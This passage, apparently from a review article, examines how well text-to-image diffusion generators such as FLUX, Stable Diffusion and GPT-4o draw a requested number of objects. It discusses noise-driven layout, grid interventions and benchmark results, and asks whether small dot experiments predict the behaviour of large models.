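Accuracy also varied widely with the number of objects. FLUX with 5,000 training pictures was right 78% of the time for fewer than ten objects, 19% for 10 to 19, 3% for 20 to 29 and 4% for 30 or more. The last group made up 42% of the test, which helps explain the low overall average of 20%. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.15 who estimated without counting would be exactly right 18% of the time for 15 objects, about 11% for 25 and about 7% for 40.

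The model's average error was about 14% of the requested number for both 10 to 19 and 20 to 29 objects, and about 19% for larger numbers. Weber's law predicts errors that grow roughly in proportion to the number, so this 12-billion-parameter generator does show a qualitative pattern familiar from dot experiments. These figures are only a rough check, though, because an average error combines random spread with any consistent tendency to draw too few or too many objects.

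### Counts that depend on the starting noise

Zhao, Wang and colleagues suspected that a diffusion model's starting noise influenced the number of objects it drew. They combined each of 100 samples of starting noise with 3,000 prompts and generated 300,000 pictures, using a version of FLUX fine-tuned on 5,000 of their drawings.

Many noise samples tended to produce a particular number of objects. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, one sample mostly produced 23 and another mostly 40, whatever the exact request. The same samples tended to produce the same numbers in a model trained on 100,000 drawings. With the same noise, objects also appeared in nearly the same places each time. The researchers conclude that the noise determines the layout and the text mainly determines what appears there, although they note that some samples had weaker tendencies.

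They then deliberately put the layout into the noise. A program chose a separate box for each requested object and changed the noise inside the boxes, during both training and generation. In the most successful version, it multiplied the noise in each box by 0.1. In a gentler version, it added a smooth bump to the noise at each box. The table gives the percentage of pictures with exactly the right number of objects.

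| Starting noise | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 19 | 20 to 29 | 30 to 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 20.0% |
| Smooth bumps | 86.7% | 62.0% | 30.0% | 12.4% | 39.2% |
| Quiet patches | 87.8% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 75.0% | 85.3% |

The improvement from 20.0% to 85.3% is large, but the program that chose the boxes had already done the counting, so the model only had to draw one rabbit in each marked place. The quiet patches also made the objects look less natural.

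The method also helped with more realistic scenes of two to six objects, such as four soccer balls on a field. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 85.0% with quiet patches and to 86.3% with smooth bumps. This gain of 10 to 12 percentage points was similar to the 9 to 10 points for fewer than ten drawings, although the gain for drawings overall was 65 points. The size of the effect was therefore similar for drawings and scenes over similar numbers of objects, at least within one generator that the researchers trained separately on each.

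### Is the limit in the architecture?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues conclude that the counting problem is inherent to the diffusion architecture, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that further training of this kind does not teach these three generators to count exactly from text.

The training method is one reason for caution. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They also limited training on every data set to 10,000 steps of 64 pictures, or 640,000 pictures in total. At that limit, a model goes through the set of 1,000 pictures 640 times but through the set of 500,000 only about once. A test of whether scale solves the problem would increase the training along with the data. Accuracy was also low on the training pictures, which could mean that there were too few added weights or training steps. The three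 generators differ in their original training data as well as in size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

Changing the layout of the pictures, with no change in architecture, made a large difference to accuracy. When the researchers placed the drawings on a fixed seven-by-seven grid, always filling it from the top left, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 52.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 20.0% to 35.5% for FLUX. A model can fill each cell of such a grid without information about the others, because cell 12, for example, contains an object whenever the request is for 12 or more. When the objects are placed at random, what belongs in one part of the image depends on what is in the other parts. This fits the account that diffusion models handle local rules better than rules about the whole picture.

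Other results also suggest that the difficulty lies in turning a number word into that many separate places. Spending more of the training on the early, noisy steps, where the layout forms, raised accuracy from 20% to 25%. The small diffusion model that drew two to seven dots perfectly on its grid had the same general architecture as many large generators. The experiments do not show whether more training, better captions or a different design would solve the problem.

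The researchers also tested whether the generators could recognise how many objects were in a finished picture. They added noise to a picture of rabbits and checked which of 50 captions, from one rabbit to 50, best helped the model predict that noise. After the fine-tuning, the correct caption was best only 3.3% of the time, against 2% by chance. They report that a second, more careful round among the 20 best captions improved the correct caption's average rank from about 20 to about 10. But a random ordering of 20 captions would give an average rank of 10.5, so the second round may not have helped. Because this test requires the model to connect the picture to a caption, a readout, as in the β-VAE experiments, would better test whether the model encodes number at all.

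### The same test on unmodified generators

The finding that noise determines the count comes from a generator trained on line drawings. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested five open generators without further training. They kept the object and starting noise the same, changed only the number in the prompt, and had people count the objects.

Their main measure, which they call *order*, uses pairs of pictures that start from the same noise and contain different numbers of objects. It is the share of these pairs in which the picture with the larger requested number contains more objects. A model that ignores the requested number scores about 50%. For comparison, the researchers simulated an estimator that follows the requested number loosely, with random errors of roughly 30% to 45%.

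| Generator | Order, requests for 2 to 8 | Order, requests for 12 to 25 | Exactly right, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated loose estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is exactly right almost as often as the loose estimator, but above ten, the number of objects it draws hardly changes with the number requested. Exact accuracy alone would not show this difference. With FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image, the count still rises with the number requested up to 25, so the claim that open generators in general stop doing this soon after ten no longer holds. These two models use language models to process the prompt, while the other three use older text encoders, but the two groups differ in too many other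 ways to identify the cause. With only 16 types of object, the order scores are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

The effect of noise only partly carried over. When the researchers changed the requested number in Stable Diffusion 3.5 among 12, 20 and 30, the picture kept most of its layout, as in the experiment with line drawings. But the number of objects people counted typically changed by a factor of about 1.5, in no consistent direction. Entirely new noise changed it by a factor of about 1.7. Counting errors can't explain the change, because different groups' counts of the same picture differed by a factor of only about 1.1.

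The researchers then kept the coarse structure of the noise and replaced only the fine detail. The layout stayed the same, but the count changed by a factor of about 1.35. So in this generator the coarse structure determines the composition of the picture but not the number of objects. The result may differ from that for the line drawings because the drawings were separate and nearly equal in size, so their positions largely determined their number. In a photograph of a crowded shelf, objects can split, merge or disappear while the light and dark areas stay the same.

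The benefit of supplying a layout did carry over from dots and shapes to a large image generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the right number of objects in 59% of pictures when it started from a noisy grid of the requested object, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. It followed the number in the grid even when the prompt contained a different one.

Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple model of why layout might matter. Suppose that an image has M places where an object can appear separately, and that the generator puts n objects into places at random. Two objects in the same place merge into one. If a share q of the objects lands at random and the rest go to free places, the expected number of missing objects is approximately

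q × n(n − 1) / (2M).

With M = 200 and q = 1, about 0.2 objects go missing out of 10, but about 6 out of 50. If half the objects go to free places, the loss at 50 falls to about 3. The model predicts better counts when prompts ask for a regular arrangement. On a scale from 0 to 1, prompts for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 for a natural scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement. This matches the prediction, but the model again predicted only the direction of the difference, and merging can't explain why most generators drew too many butterflies.

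### Size, position and rotation

Counting is the most common test, but experiments with dots and shapes also cover other properties. Sethi and colleagues prompted eight pretrained generators for red circles or arrows on a white background, specifying their number, position, size or direction. The table gives the results for four of the generators.

| Generator | Count (1 to 10) | Position (9 areas) | Size (6 diameters) | Rotation (8 directions) |
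|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 32.5% | 11.1% | 26.7% | 13.8% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 41.0% | 32.2% | 20.0% | 35.6% |
| Shuttle 3 | 49.2% | 61.2% | 16.7% | 31.7% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 58.0% | 89.4% | 16.7% | 74.4% |

The best result for count was 58%, and no generator followed the requested size better than chance. When the requested diameter rose from 10% to 90% of the picture's width, the drawn diameter rose by an average of between 1% and 6% of the width. PixArt-Σ scored 11.1% for position, the same as a generator would score by putting every circle in the same one of the nine areas.

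Results from the small models that Sethi and colleagues trained from scratch would have wrongly predicted which properties are difficult for FLUX.2 klein. Slightly outside their training range, the small models were best at size and worst at position, while the reverse is true of FLUX.2 klein. The tests differ, though, and Sethi and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages. The small models were given exact numbers, had been trained only on circles or arrows, and were tested on values outside their training range. Nobody knows which sizes and positions were in the pretrained generators' training data.

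The small model that received its requests as sentences is a closer match to FLUX.2 klein. It was much worse on unseen sizes than on unseen angles, and FLUX.2 klein was also worse on sizes. This suggests that small models could predict more if researchers gave them the same kind of input as large ones. But the sentence experiment covers a single training run and did not include position, and nobody used it to make a prediction in advance.

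### How current are the counting results?

Commercial generators have improved since DALL-E 3 scored 32%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues had people count the objects in pictures by several 2025 systems. GPT-4o averaged 71% for requests of one to ten objects, and about 78% when requests for ten are excluded. The same paper repeats an older claim that the best models struggle to exceed 50% for single-digit numbers, but given GPT-4o's results, that claim was already out of date.

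GPT-4o's accuracy was perfect for up to three objects, between 55% and 65% for six to nine, and only 12.5% for ten. FLUX.1-pro's fell from 52.5% for nine to 5% for ten. A noisy estimator would do only slightly worse at ten than at nine. The sharp drop may occur because nine objects fit into three rows of three, but the researchers did not test this.

Wadhwa and colleagues included five commercial systems in their NumBench test, which covers numbers up to 100. All of them got worse as the number rose. The best score was below 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects, and no system scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. The scoring program adds up the detectors' confidence values rather than counting correct pictures, so ten perfectly drawn objects with a confidence of 0.8 each count as eight and score 0.8. Half the prompts also asked for defects, such as "merged" or "cropped" objects, that make counting harder.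 The scores are therefore good evidence that performance declines as the number rises, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary request succeeds.

NumBench appeared in 2026, but its OpenAI pictures date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3. None of these studies tests counting in an identified newest-generation commercial system, and none distinguishes systems that plan a layout or check the picture before showing it from those that don't. The published figures describe generators from 2024, 2025 and, for some open models, early 2026. How well the best systems count in October 2026 is an open question, so assuming that they still fail would be a mistake.

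Adding planning and checking to a generator could change the results a great deal. Suppose that a generator draws ten objects correctly 12.5% of the time and a second program counts them without error. With up to ten independent attempts, the combined system will succeed 74% of the time, even though the generator itself is no better. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi raise a similar point about proprietary systems, which might run an object detector or write counting code without users seeing it. A dot experiment on a generator alone cannot predict how such a combined system performs.

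### Why a simple result may not carry over

One obstacle is that the model in many small experiments receives the exact value as a number, while a text-to-image generator receives words or digits, which it may not treat as a quantity. When asked for eight dots, FLUX and DALL-E 2 sometimes arranged the wrong number of dots in the shape of the digit 8.

How well a generator handles number also depends on the kind of object. For 12 to 25 objects, SDXL's order score was 65% for ordinary objects and 78% for objects that Yue and Vance chose because they usually appear as separate items. Dots are about as separate as objects can be, so experiments with them may overestimate how well a generator handles number in other pictures.

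Differences in training data also make prediction difficult. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi analysed captions from two public collections, one with about 3 million pictures and one with 400 million. Small numbers were far more common than large ones, and some captions gave a number unrelated to what the picture showed. Experimenters usually make every number equally common and every label correct. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin also caution in *Estimating the distribution of numerosity and non-numerical visual magnitudes in natural scenes* (2025) that synthetic training pictures might not reflect the statistics of natural environments.

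Finally, the number of possible combinations multiplies with each added feature. The discs in the 2018 experiments had about 2,000 possible combinations of size, position and share of red. Ten features with ten values each have 10 billion. Even if each of the 400 million pictures in the larger collection showed a different combination, they would cover only 4% of these. In small experiments, models often had to be trained on at least 50% of the combinations before they reliably produced the missing ones.

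This last argument is weaker than it seems, because a model may not need to see all 10 billion combinations. It may need to see only every pair of values. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 4,500 pairs of values to learn. Each picture shows 45 of them, and a few hundred well-chosen pictures could show them all. But if some features interact in threes or fours, as object type, number and arrangement might, the number of pictures needed grows quickly. Experiments with two to four features can't establish which is the case for ten.

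### What the simple tests got right

Defenders of simple probes can reply that the probes found real weaknesses. The GANs and VAEs of 2018 drew the wrong number of dots, and years later, generators with thousands of times as many parameters still drew the wrong number of objects. Small experiments also indicated that models need training on a wide range of combinations, and Sethi and colleagues suggest that developers may have to choose training data that includes them.

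The reply about counting is partly convincing, because the error persisted across very different models. In both small and large generators, small numbers are easier, errors grow with the number, and a regular layout helps. These qualitative patterns give researchers good reason to test any new generator on number. However, researchers could have found the weakness just as easily by asking a large generator for seven apples. The simple experiments are more useful for studying causes, since nobody can retrain a commercial system a dozen times to measure the effects of layout or coverage.

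Evidence from large generators is mixed on whether training coverage explains how accurately they draw a requested number of objects. They draw common, small numbers better than rare, large ones. But in the captions that Testolin, Hou and Zorzi analysed, round numbers such as 10, 20 and 30 were more common than the general decline in frequency for larger numbers would suggest. If frequency were the main cause, generators should do relatively well on round numbers. Instead, GPT-4o and FLUX.1-pro did far worse at ten than at nine. In five of the seven tests in which Yue and Vance requested both 25 and 30 objects, the typical picture contained fewer objects when they requested 30 than when they requested 25. Captions with round numbers may be less exact, which could explain part of this.

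The training experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues is a more direct test because its training data included every number from 1 to 50 equally often, with correct captions. Accuracy still fell from 78% for numbers below ten to 4% for numbers of 30 or more. Balancing the data reduced the average error considerably, so coverage matters for large generators too. However, it was not enough for exact counting.

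The same method could provide the missing test of transfer. Researchers could train a large generator further on discs that are 30% or 40% red. Before training, they would record the 2018 prediction that it will most often draw discs that are 35% red. The experiment would test a numerical prediction on a modern model, with the added training pictures known exactly.
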